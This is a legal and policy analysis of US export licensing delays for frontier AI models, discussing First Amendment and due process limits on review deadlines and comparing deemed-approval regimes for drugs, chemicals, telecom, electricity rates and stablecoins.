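The official average processing time for license applications at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work in 2025. The 62-day average is within the 90-day limit, but exporters of advanced technology describe much longer waits.

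*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. About 56% said their average review took more than 180 days, and only 22% said theirs fell within the 90-day limit. Several said that applications, mainly for China, sat at the final stage while staff waited for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. The regulation has no exception for such waits.

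*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) cites a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, in which 31% had licences pending for one to two years. About a third complained of delays in "deemed export" licences, which a company needs before it can share controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. An AI developer with many foreign researchers would depend on these licences.

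Both samples are small, and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys. But the surveys and the official average can both be right, because the average includes routine sales to allies and leaves out applications that are still undecided. A licence for a frontier model would probably take longer than average, because the model would be a sensitive item with no established licensing policy. BIS also can't use application fees to fund more reviewers, as the FDA does, because the U.S. Code forbids it to charge them.

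### One signature to restrict

BIS imposed the June requirement through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

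At a House hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. He distinguished the letters from licences, saying "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

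The government can therefore restrict a model much faster than it can license one. A letter takes effect the day it arrives. This one was to last until BIS replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. To sell to foreign users in the meantime, Anthropic would have had to apply for licences through the ordinary online portal and wait for the agencies to complete the steps above. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the requirement himself after two weeks, so the 90-day limit had no visible effect on the outcome.

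R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the preclearance regime that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, and says it was imposed with less process than the voluntary framework. The claim about process is hard to dispute on timing, since the voluntary framework at least had a 30-day limit on one stage.

### Claims that survive the exemption

A delayed applicant could still ask for mandamus, because the exemption covers the APA but doesn't mention the separate mandamus statute. But mandamus requires a clear duty, and the duty here is weak. The 2018 Act calls for decisions "in an expeditious manner" and says they should generally take 30 days, though only as the "sense of Congress". BIS calls its 90-day limit statutory, but the limit appears in a regulation, and BIS can satisfy it by sending the file to the President.

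A company could instead argue that officials had no power to require a licence. Courts allow such claims even when Congress has closed off ordinary review. *Court Finds Jurisdiction Over Department of Commerce Reversal of Export Control Denial* (Mehnert, 1988) describes how the D.C. Circuit reviewed one set of export orders despite statutory language that seemed to forbid it. But the company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority, which is difficult. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang that the Commerce Department had blacklisted over forced labour.

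The June letter might have been easier to challenge because it treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still thought the department's legal case was plausible for the model's weights and arguably for dangerous outputs, but much less clear for a ban on all foreign use.

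Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive thrown out, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so the government had an obvious argument that the case was moot.

The exemption doesn't block constitutional claims either. A developer might claim that officials were delaying its application to punish it for its views. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly says the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 in retaliation for the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. In the lawsuit over that label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record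 justifying its actions as "slim". Motive is harder to prove when officials delay, because they may have written nothing down.

### When the licence is for speech

A law that requires permission before someone may speak is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has long treated delay as part of the harm, because a film stays out of cinemas whether the censor bans it or never answers.

Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that it would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law didn't guarantee a quick decision. Under the ruling, the law must set a brief period within which the censor either licenses a film or goes to court to stop it. The censor must also prove that the film isn't protected speech,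 and the court must rule promptly.

The Supreme Court has seldom said how many days count as "brief". It did so in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs officers seizing allegedly obscene pictures. To keep the statute constitutional, the Court read into it a limit of 14 days for the government to start a court case and 60 more for the district court to decide it. The total of 74 days, which covers both the official decision and the judge's ruling, is less than S. 5616 would have given the regulator alone.

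*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) is the case most relevant to a review period whose start officials can delay. Dallas required licences for sexually oriented businesses and gave the police chief 30 days to issue one, but the premises first had to pass health, fire and building inspections, and the inspectors had no deadline. Six justices agreed that this was unconstitutional. Three of them thought that the city, unlike Maryland's censors, didn't have to go to court itself, but they still required a firm time limit and prompt access to a judge. A 90-day AI review that begins only when an official accepts the file has the same flaw as the Dallas ordinance.

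The Court relaxed these rules in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, and campaigners for legalising marijuana objected that the scheme lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The justices unanimously held that the scheme didn't need them, because officials granted permits without regard to what anyone planned to say. A content-neutral scheme needs only adequate standards that a court can enforce. Chicago did have a 14-day deadline, which officials could extend to 28 days.

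### Encryption and the same 90 days

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The government told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. By the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing.

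In May 1999 a panel of that court ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. She then applied *Freedman* to the regulation that still governs export licences. Officials had to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline, so a referral could make the limit meaningless. She also objected that internal appeals had no firm time limit and that rejected applicants couldn't go to court. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for scrambling messages, not a way of expressing ideas.

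The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September, less than five months after issuing it, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the opinion is not a precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel could rule, and a district court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. A developer can still use the original panel's reasoning, and the gap that panel identified in the 90-day limit is still there.

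The Sixth Circuit similarly held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, and the decision remains precedent in four midwestern and southern states. The court accepted that national security could justify some restrictions, but it did not address how quickly the government must decide.

### Is a model speech?

Free speech protection may differ for source code, weights and outputs. Source code has the best claim to it, since people write it and other people read it. But an AI licence would rarely depend on the training code, which is of little use for attacking a hospital's computers without the model it produces.

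EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free speech concerns as the old controls on encryption, because software carries ideas and technical knowledge and people need good tools to express themselves. Publishing a model's weights also lets researchers study and alter it, much as Bernstein's readers could study Snuffle. But a file of billions of numbers means nothing to a person reading it. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and expressly left open the status of object code, the version that only a machine can use. Weights are closer to object code. Rozenshtein describes them as "the actual technology item itself", which fits export law better than the First Amendment.

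For a closed model, the free speech claim has to rest on outputs, since users never receive the weights. Chatbots produce text and images, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to provide it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Legion made a related argument, calling Fable and its outputs "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the emergency-powers statute. That exemption doesn't apply under the 2018 Act, though the essay finds similar free speech values in the export rules' exception for published software.

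Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody is speaking when a model answers, because its developers don't choose or even foresee the particular words. A federal judge in Florida was also doubtful in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, the judge declined at that early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

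The government's own legal theory could help a developer. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous outputs might fall under export control because the rules define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items. If officials restrict a model because of the information in its answers, they will struggle to argue that the answers aren't speech or that the restriction is content-neutral.

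That second question may decide more cases than the first. Even if a model is speech, a regulator that tests whether it can break into computers unaided is looking at what the software does. Courts have treated restrictions on the working features of code as content-neutral, and *Thomas* would then apply. A regulator that tests whether a model will produce instructions for making a pathogen is judging the information in its output, and one that tested for political bias would clearly be judging content. A single licence could easily cover all three tests, and Congress would then be safest assuming that *Freedman* applies. That means a firm time limit on every stage, including the completeness check, and quick access to a court. *Freedman* doesn't require automatic approval, so a deemed denial that the developer could challenge at once might well be enough.

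### When waiting destroys the value

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. This applies whether or not a model is speech, but the developer has to show that it had a liberty or property interest at stake. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a property interest in a benefit only if the law entitles them to it, so hoping to receive it isn't enough.

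Someone who already holds a licence has strong legal protection against delay. New York's racing authorities suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. State law gave officials up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning whether it was justified. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this violated due process. Officials could suspend a trainer before holding a hearing, but they then had to provide a prompt hearing and decision.

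Whether a decision is prompt depends on the harm from delay, the government's reasons for it and the risk of a mistake. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president, but a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave regulators independent grounds for acting. No such independent check supported the June letter, and 90 days is a much larger share of a frontier model's commercial life than of a banker's career.

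National security doesn't remove the right to respond. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a presidential order had forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Anthropic could have made much the same complaint, because the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. The government would have replied that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court stated in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). It would have added that Anthropic lost its American sales only because it couldn't tell its users apart.

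A developer waiting for its first licence has a weaker claim, and its strength depends largely on how Congress words the statute. The developer is entitled to a licence if the regulator "shall" license any model that passes listed tests and its model passes, but not if the regulator "may" license a model it considers safe. The Supreme Court protected an entitlement of that kind in *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982). An Illinois commission had 120 days to hold a conference on a worker's discrimination complaint but scheduled it five days late, and the state's courts ruled that the worker had lost his claim. The justices unanimously disagreed, because a state can't extinguish a person's claim through its own officials' mistake.

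A late AI licence would seldom cause such a clear-cut loss. The developer keeps its application, which loses value as rivals release newer models, and no court has held that due process protects against that kind of loss. A due process claim would be most useful against an emergency hold on a model already on sale, since a hearing within days could still save most of the model's commercial life.

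## Automatic approval when the agency does not decide

Under deemed approval, the law treats an application as approved if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. Courts can order a late regulator to decide, but they won't grant the licence themselves. Congress has never applied deemed approval to AI models, so the evidence on how it works comes from the regulation of drugs, chemicals, telephone companies and digital money.

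An official who approves an application normally finds that the product meets the legal standard and explains why. The official can also attach conditions. For example, an AI regulator might license a model only if the developer keeps a particular filter switched on and the model answers detailed biology questions only for verified researchers. A deemed approval grants the application as submitted, without findings, reasons or conditions written for that product.

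Automatic approval rewards developers for asking for a lot. Suppose a developer applies to release a model that can run its own code, and the testers are leaning towards approving it without that ability. If they miss the deadline, the developer can release the full version. Congress could write standard conditions into the statute to bind every licensee, but it can't know in advance what testers would have found in a particular model.

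### Clinical trials after 30 days

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. No official has to sign an approval, so the rule is similar to a notice requirement with a 30-day wait. The FDA puts roughly one in ten new applications on hold.

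Letting a drug trial begin when the FDA does not respond is less risky than it sounds, because other safeguards apply. The application has to include laboratory safety data, usually from animals. A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, and an independent ethics board has to approve it separately. The FDA can also put the trial on hold at any later point if something goes wrong, and the company can't sell the drug until the FDA actively approves it.

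### New chemicals, before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used a similar default with few of those protections. A manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and the EPA could extend the period to 180 days for good cause. If the EPA took no action within that period, the manufacturer could start production.

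The law didn't require the company to test the chemical first. The EPA estimated in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. To restrict an untested chemical, officials generally had to find that it might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without test data.

By 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or about 11%. That is close to the FDA's rate of clinical holds, but it is much less reassuring. FDA reviewers have safety data when they let a trial go ahead. EPA reviewers often had to estimate a chemical's hazards by comparing it with similar ones, so an unsafe chemical could get through because they had found no reason to stop it.

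In 2016 Congress ended automatic approval for new chemicals. The EPA must now make a finding on each one, and a company can manufacture a chemical without restrictions only if the agency finds that it is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The EPA still has 90 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the finding.

The new law applied immediately to notices that the EPA was already reviewing. By early 2017 about 600 cases were pending, roughly twice the usual number. That August the EPA announced that it had cleared the excess, but the delays returned, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA usually missed the 90-day limit. Companies used to be free to start production on day 91 if the EPA had not acted, and without that default they have little to bargain with. Losing it can't be the only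 cause of the delays, because the 2016 law also gave the EPA more work on each chemical.

The required finding also gives opponents something to challenge. In August 2026, two non-governmental organisations went to the Ninth Circuit to challenge the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Under the old law, the EPA could have allowed both chemicals by doing nothing, and the groups would have had no finding to challenge.

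### Telephone rules after a year of silence

Since 1996, a telephone company has been able to petition the FCC for forbearance, which is a decision to stop applying a regulation to that company. Forbearance lifts a rule instead of granting a licence, but it can also be approved by default. According to a D.C. Circuit (2006) opinion, the FCC has one year to act and can give itself another 90 days. If it does not act by then, the law treats the petition as granted.

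Verizon asked the FCC for relief from several sets of rules on its broadband services. In March 2006, with one of the FCC's five seats empty, the commissioners split two to two on a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The deadline passed without a decision, and the FCC announced in a press release that the petition had been granted by operation of law, meaning automatically under the statute. Verizon got everything it had asked for, more than the two commissioners who backed the draft had wanted to give it.

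Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said the petition covered all of Verizon's common-carriage-type duties (roughly, to serve customers on fair and equal terms) in its dealings with businesses. The group saw the outcome as part of a steady removal of rules from high-speed internet access.

Another telephone company, Qwest, waited the full year and 90 days for an answer on old price controls, and the FCC then refused. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FCC Delays as Long as Possible, Keeps Price Controls* criticized the commission as unwilling to reconsider outdated regulation. But Qwest did get an answer, while the same agency had left consumer groups waiting almost five years in the *TRAC* case. One petition doesn't prove much, but this is what we would expect if the prospect of automatic approval forces an agency to decide and the agency uses all the time it has.

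### Stablecoin issuers after 120 days

The newest of these regimes covers payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires an issuer to get approval from a financial regulator. The regulator has 30 days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete and, if not, what is missing. It must decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, and it may refuse only if the applicant's activities would be "unsafe or unsound".

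Two of the regulators have proposed rules for what happens if they miss a deadline. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed that an application would count as approved if the agency didn't act on it within 120 days. Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act Implementation* (2026) adds that if the FDIC failed to send its completeness notice in time, the application would automatically count as complete. Officials therefore couldn't gain time by leaving a file unopened, as they could have under S. 5616. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed the same 120-day default, according to KPMG.

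Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Proposes Application Process for GENIUS Act Compliance* (2025) notes that the FDIC's proposal would also bar the agency from rejecting an issuer merely for using an open or decentralised network. A rejected applicant could ask for a hearing, and a final decision would be due within 60 days after the hearing.

The 120-day rule has no track record yet. The regulators missed their own 18 July deadline for writing the rules (The Block, *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules*, 2026), but the law's effective date of 18 January 2027 didn't move. When the OCC issued guidance on 21 October, it still wasn't accepting applications because the White House budget office hadn't given the forms final approval. The 120 days can't start until the agency accepts an application. Even a complete application filed on 21 October wouldn't have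 reached day 120 until 18 February, a month after issuing stablecoins without approval becomes a crime.

*OCC Outlines Waiver Process for Stablecoin Issuers Ahead of GENIUS Act Deadline* (2026) reports that the OCC generally expects to grant waivers that let existing issuers keep operating while their applications are pending, but expects new issuers to wait for approval. It also describes the 120 days as running from the OCC's determination that an application is complete, whereas the Act counts from receipt. If the OCC applies that wording literally, its completeness check could extend the wait by up to 30 days.

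Congress set different defaults for different applicants. A public company that isn't mainly in finance, which would include the big technology companies, can't issue a stablecoin unless a special committee votes unanimously to allow it, so the company remains barred if the committee does nothing. An AI law could likewise approve ordinary applications automatically when the agency misses its deadline, but require a vote to approve the ones that worried legislators most.

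| Regime | Time allowed | If the agency is silent | What officials must do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 30 days | The trial may start | Impose a hold |
| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Production may start | Restrict the chemical, usually after finding a possible risk |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company waits and gets its fee back | Nothing |
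| Telecom forbearance | One year, extendable by 90 days | The rules stop applying | Deny the petition by majority vote |
| Stablecoins | 120 days | The issuer has approval | Find the applicant unsafe or unsound |

### *Sprint Nextel*: no decision to review

Verizon's rivals challenged the deemed grant in court. They argued that the petition had failed because a tied vote leaves things as they are. If the petition had not failed, they said, the grant was an arbitrary decision that the court should strike down.

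The challengers lost on both points in the D.C. Circuit's *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). The court reasoned that it could review only agency action, and the FCC had not acted. "Congress, not the Commission," had granted Verizon's petition, the court wrote. It added that courts review an agency's reasons as well as its result, and the FCC had given none. The two commissioners who voted for the draft had published a statement, but they didn't speak for the FCC, and they hadn't supported the full grant that Verizon received.

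The rivals warned that the FCC could now avoid court review of any petition it wanted to grant by letting the deadline pass. The D.C. Circuit replied that this followed from the system Congress had chosen, and that nobody had shown that the commissioners acted in bad faith. It admitted that the rule prevented courts from reviewing what might be "the hardest cases", since those are likely to divide a commission evenly.

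Commissioners could easily split evenly over a frontier model. If two thought it too dangerous to release and two thought the tests were flawed, automatic approval would let it go on sale, and no court could review whether either pair was right.

### *Public Citizen*: $3 billion by default

FERC reviews wholesale electricity prices under a different default. When a utility or regional market operator files a new rate, the rate takes effect after 60 days' notice unless the commission intervenes.

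In February 2014 the operator of New England's electricity market held its annual auction for capacity, in which it pays power plants to be available three years later. Too few suppliers competed, so administrative pricing rules applied, and the region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the state of Connecticut asked FERC to decide whether the prices were reasonable and whether anyone had manipulated the market.

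FERC asked the operator for more information and received it on 17 July. The four commissioners at the time split evenly. Two saw evidence that a supplier had used market power and wanted to examine the prices, while the other two would have approved them. Sixty-one days after the information arrived, FERC's secretary announced that the prices had taken effect.

In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit followed *Sprint Nextel* and dismissed the case. A tie vote was not an order, and the law didn't require FERC to hold a hearing or block an unreasonable price, so there was no duty for a court to enforce. FERC's chair had argued that the commission couldn't examine the prices if the operator had followed its approved procedure. The judges called that reading "questionable at best" but had no power to correct it.

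Opponents could still file a new complaint against the prices, but they would then have to prove that the prices were unlawful. A default can therefore shift the burden of proof to opponents as well as let the product through. Someone worried about an AI model that had gone on sale by default would probably also have to prove that it was dangerous, without the tests that the regulator never finished.

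The wording of the default can affect whether a court will review an automatic approval. Federal law treats a gambling agreement between a tribe and a state as approved if the Interior Secretary doesn't act within 45 days, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the statute. In *Amador County, California v. Kenneth Salazar, et al* (2011), as summarised by Justia, a county argued that the land covered by one such agreement didn't qualify. The court agreed to review the approval because the limiting words meant the Secretary had a duty to reject an unlawful agreement.

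An AI statute could borrow those words and approve a model when the agency does not decide, but only to the extent that the model met the statute's safety standard. Opponents could then sue. Judges can determine from documents whether land belongs to a tribe, but they would have very little evidence for deciding whether an untested model is safe.

### What Congress changed in 2018

The judges in *Public Citizen* said any remedy had to come from Congress, and two years later Congress provided one in section 205(g) of the Federal Power Act. According to *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*, the aim was to stop a tied vote from taking away people's appeal rights.

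The amendment keeps the default, so the new rate still takes effect. FERC's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* describes two additions. The law now treats a two-two split as an order accepting the rate, which opponents can ask the commission to reconsider and then challenge in court. Every commissioner must also explain their view in a written statement. Gibson Dunn (2018) notes that the change also covers a commission with too few members to act.

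It was first tested after another tie in September 2021, over bidding rules for the capacity market that serves about 50 million people from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) points out the resulting puzzle of how judges can assess a commission's reasons when its members completely disagree.

In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit gave the usual deference to the commissioners who would have accepted the new rules and found that they had reasoned properly from the evidence. It rejected power generators' argument that a divided commission has no reasons, so every rate that took effect this way must be invalid. It also rejected state regulators' argument that the judges should decide for themselves whether the rules were reasonable.

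The opponents therefore got their review, but they lost, and the review came 26 months after the tie, with the new rules in force throughout. Opponents of an AI license would need a way to ask a court for a quick suspension, and even a quick suspension would come too late for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Section 205(g) covers ties and missing quorums but not an agency that runs out of time, a narrower gap that would matter more for AI. S. 5616 would have put one Under Secretary in charge of reviews, so there could be no tied votes. The most likely cause of an automatic approval would be unfinished testing, which would leave a court with no written views to examine. An AI law that used automatic approval would need to require the regulator to publish, on the day the approval took effect, which tests it had completed, the results and why it hadn't decided.

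### The case for making silence a yes

When an agency misses an ordinary deadline, the applicant loses sales while officials lose nothing. Automatic approval gives officials a strong reason to settle the easy cases early, because if they miss the date they may have to explain why a product they never reviewed is on the market. It also spares the applicant a lawsuit over the delay, which for a frontier model would probably last longer than the product's commercial life.

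Automatic approval also protects applicants from political stalling. An official who dislikes a company's chief executive can hold up an ordinary application for months by not acting on it, and the company will struggle to prove a motive. If applications are approved automatically at the deadline, the official can block one only by refusing it openly, with reasons that a court can examine. This would help AI developers considerably, given how freely officials improvised in June and July 2026.

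But the protection doesn't work against an official who wants to help a company, because the official can do that by letting the deadline pass. Verizon's rivals worried about this, and it is more serious when the favour is the release of a dangerous model. A corrupt or merely sympathetic regulator could let a model through without signing a document, and opponents might have nothing to challenge.

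Supporters can fairly answer that officials would be taking a risk by letting through a model that later caused a disaster. That risk would probably restrain them where the danger is obvious.

Where the danger isn't obvious, officials can say that they ran out of time, and nobody's name is on the approval.

### Overload, thin staffing and difficult files

Automatic approval also lets through any model the agency didn't get to, and the models that take longest to test may be the ones that most need testing. Suppose a regulator with one test team and a 60-day deadline receives three models on the same day. Two are routine and need 20 days of testing each, while the third has unusual capabilities and needs 50.

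If the team starts with the routine models, it finishes both by day 40. It then has 20 days for the difficult model, which goes on sale with 30 days of testing undone. If the team starts with the difficult model, it finishes on day 50, and both routine models receive automatic approval. The second order is safer, but officials who report the share of applications they decided on time would report two out of three with the first order and only one out of three with the second.

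Adding a second team would solve this, so under deemed approval the budget partly determines how strict the law is. Congress could weaken the licensing system without repealing it by funding too few testers. A president could get a similar result at a commission by leaving seats empty until it had too few members to refuse anything. A government shutdown could also weaken the system by accident, since the one in 2025 lasted longer than the 30-day review period for a clinical trial.

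When a missed deadline means automatic approval, a developer has an incentive to overload the agency by filing a huge application or adding new material late. The FCC faced forbearance petitions that changed after filing, and in 2009 it began requiring them to be complete when filed. An agency can also pause the deadline or deny an application to prevent automatic approval, but if it does so whenever it is busy, the rule no longer protects anyone from delay.

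### Models that can be recalled and models that can't

These arguments lead to different conclusions depending on how a developer releases its model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Suppose an agency has 60 days to decide on a license, and testing would reveal a serious danger in the model on day 90. If the model is approved automatically on day 60 and sold as a hosted service, the public is exposed for about 30 days, provided that the testers keep working and the regulator can order a shutdown. If the developer publishes the weights on day 60, the regulator can only warn people on day 90 about a model that is already circulating.

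A hosted model therefore suits deemed approval much better, though its release isn't fully reversible either. Shutting it down doesn't retrieve instructions it has already given for making a pathogen, or repair a network already broken into. Thieves might also copy the weights while the model is running. The longer a model is on sale, the more customers depend on it, which makes officials reluctant to withdraw it. Legion LegalTech, for example, sued within two weeks of losing Fable 5.

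The regulator also needs the legal power to act on problems it finds after the deadline. The FDA can stop a clinical trial at any time, and *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the stablecoin rules provide for revoking an approval in some circumstances. The APA generally requires an agency to give a licensee notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence, with an exception for public safety. An AI statute would do better to state that a deemed approval covers hosted access only, and that the regulator can suspend the approval while it finishes testing.

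The case against automatic approval is much stronger for open weights, because the regulator can't reverse a mistaken release. If the regulator is late, the developer loses time and perhaps a good part of the model's value, but it can still publish later. Congress came to a similar position on drugs and chemicals, whether or not it reasoned this way. A small drug trial can still begin if the FDA doesn't respond, and the FDA can stop it later. But a company can no longer start manufacturing a chemical that might stay in soil and water for decades without a decision from the regulator.

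If open-weight models needed explicit approval, their developers could face indefinite delay. They would need some other protection, such as a deemed denial, which would treat the agency's failure to decide as a refusal they could challenge in court. Current US practice comes closer to placing the stricter requirements on closed models, since the August framework reportedly covers only those.

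## What deadlines do to the quality of review

Meeting a deadline can make an agency's review worse. Officials with a week left may approve a product they would have refused after another month, or approve it with weaker warnings. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in drugs and patents, because regulators there make many dated decisions and some mistakes later come to light. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models.

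### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The debate began in 2008, when Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal, and Carpenter's team published corrected results. Carpenter then tested the idea again with other co-authors and more years of data.

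Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checked whether the FDA's review goals change when it makes decisions. Using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance in each month of review that a drug still waiting would win approval. For priority drugs under the six-month goal, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and it fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. No such peak appeared before the goals existed.

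Standard drugs offer a neater test because Congress's 1997 renewal of the fee programme brought a shorter goal, 10 months instead of 12. These are the estimated approval rates, relative to the statistical model's baseline:

| When the company applied | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the goals | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Under the 12-month goal | 0.40 | 11.70 | 1.50 |
| Under the 10-month goal | 7.77 | 3.80 | 1.79 |

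The peak moved by two months when the goal changed. The fall after month 10 in the last row isn't statistically significant, but it is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would explain the shift.

The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 of these drugs after approval. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time, allowing for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and how many treatments already existed.

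The drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also received about 70% more safety alerts. Their manufacturers were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form, such as a particular tablet, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These numbers are less precise than they look because few drugs are withdrawn. The standard error for withdrawals implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32, so the data support some increase but give little indication of its size.

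Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff finalize the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Advisory committees also reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines took effect. Committee reviews seemed rarer still for drugs that the FDA approved near the deadline, but only one of the two statistical models confirmed this.

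### Rushed decisions or hard cases?

A regulator that never rushes could produce the same pattern. Suppose it receives 100 drug applications. It approves 60 easy ones by month five, and two of those drugs later cause serious trouble. The other 40 are difficult and take the full ten months to approve, and four of those drugs cause serious trouble. The rate of serious trouble is 10% for drugs approved near the deadline and about 3% for those approved earlier. Every reviewer took as long as the work required, so removing the deadline would not change either rate.

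The controls for priority status and existing treatments help with this problem, but a drug can be hard to judge for reasons that no database records. A more persuasive check in the 2012 study compares near-deadline drugs with drugs whose reviews had taken a similar time before the goals existed. The two groups had different safety records, which difficulty alone would not explain, because hard cases were slow in the earlier period too. The comparison is still imperfect because medicines and the methods for detecting side effects changed between the two periods.

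The FDA's own researchers disagree. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covers 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the team couldn't predict either outcome from how close to the goal date the FDA had approved the drug.

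Two members of the team, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply to Carpenter. That doesn't justify dismissing the study, but its results need caution because it included only 11 withdrawals. Moving three or four drugs from one group to the other could create or erase a large effect. Schick and colleagues concluded that these dangers "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review", which would mean that extra weeks of review add little safety. But they showed only that a few easily counted features of an application don't predict trouble, so a reviewer with more time might still find something.

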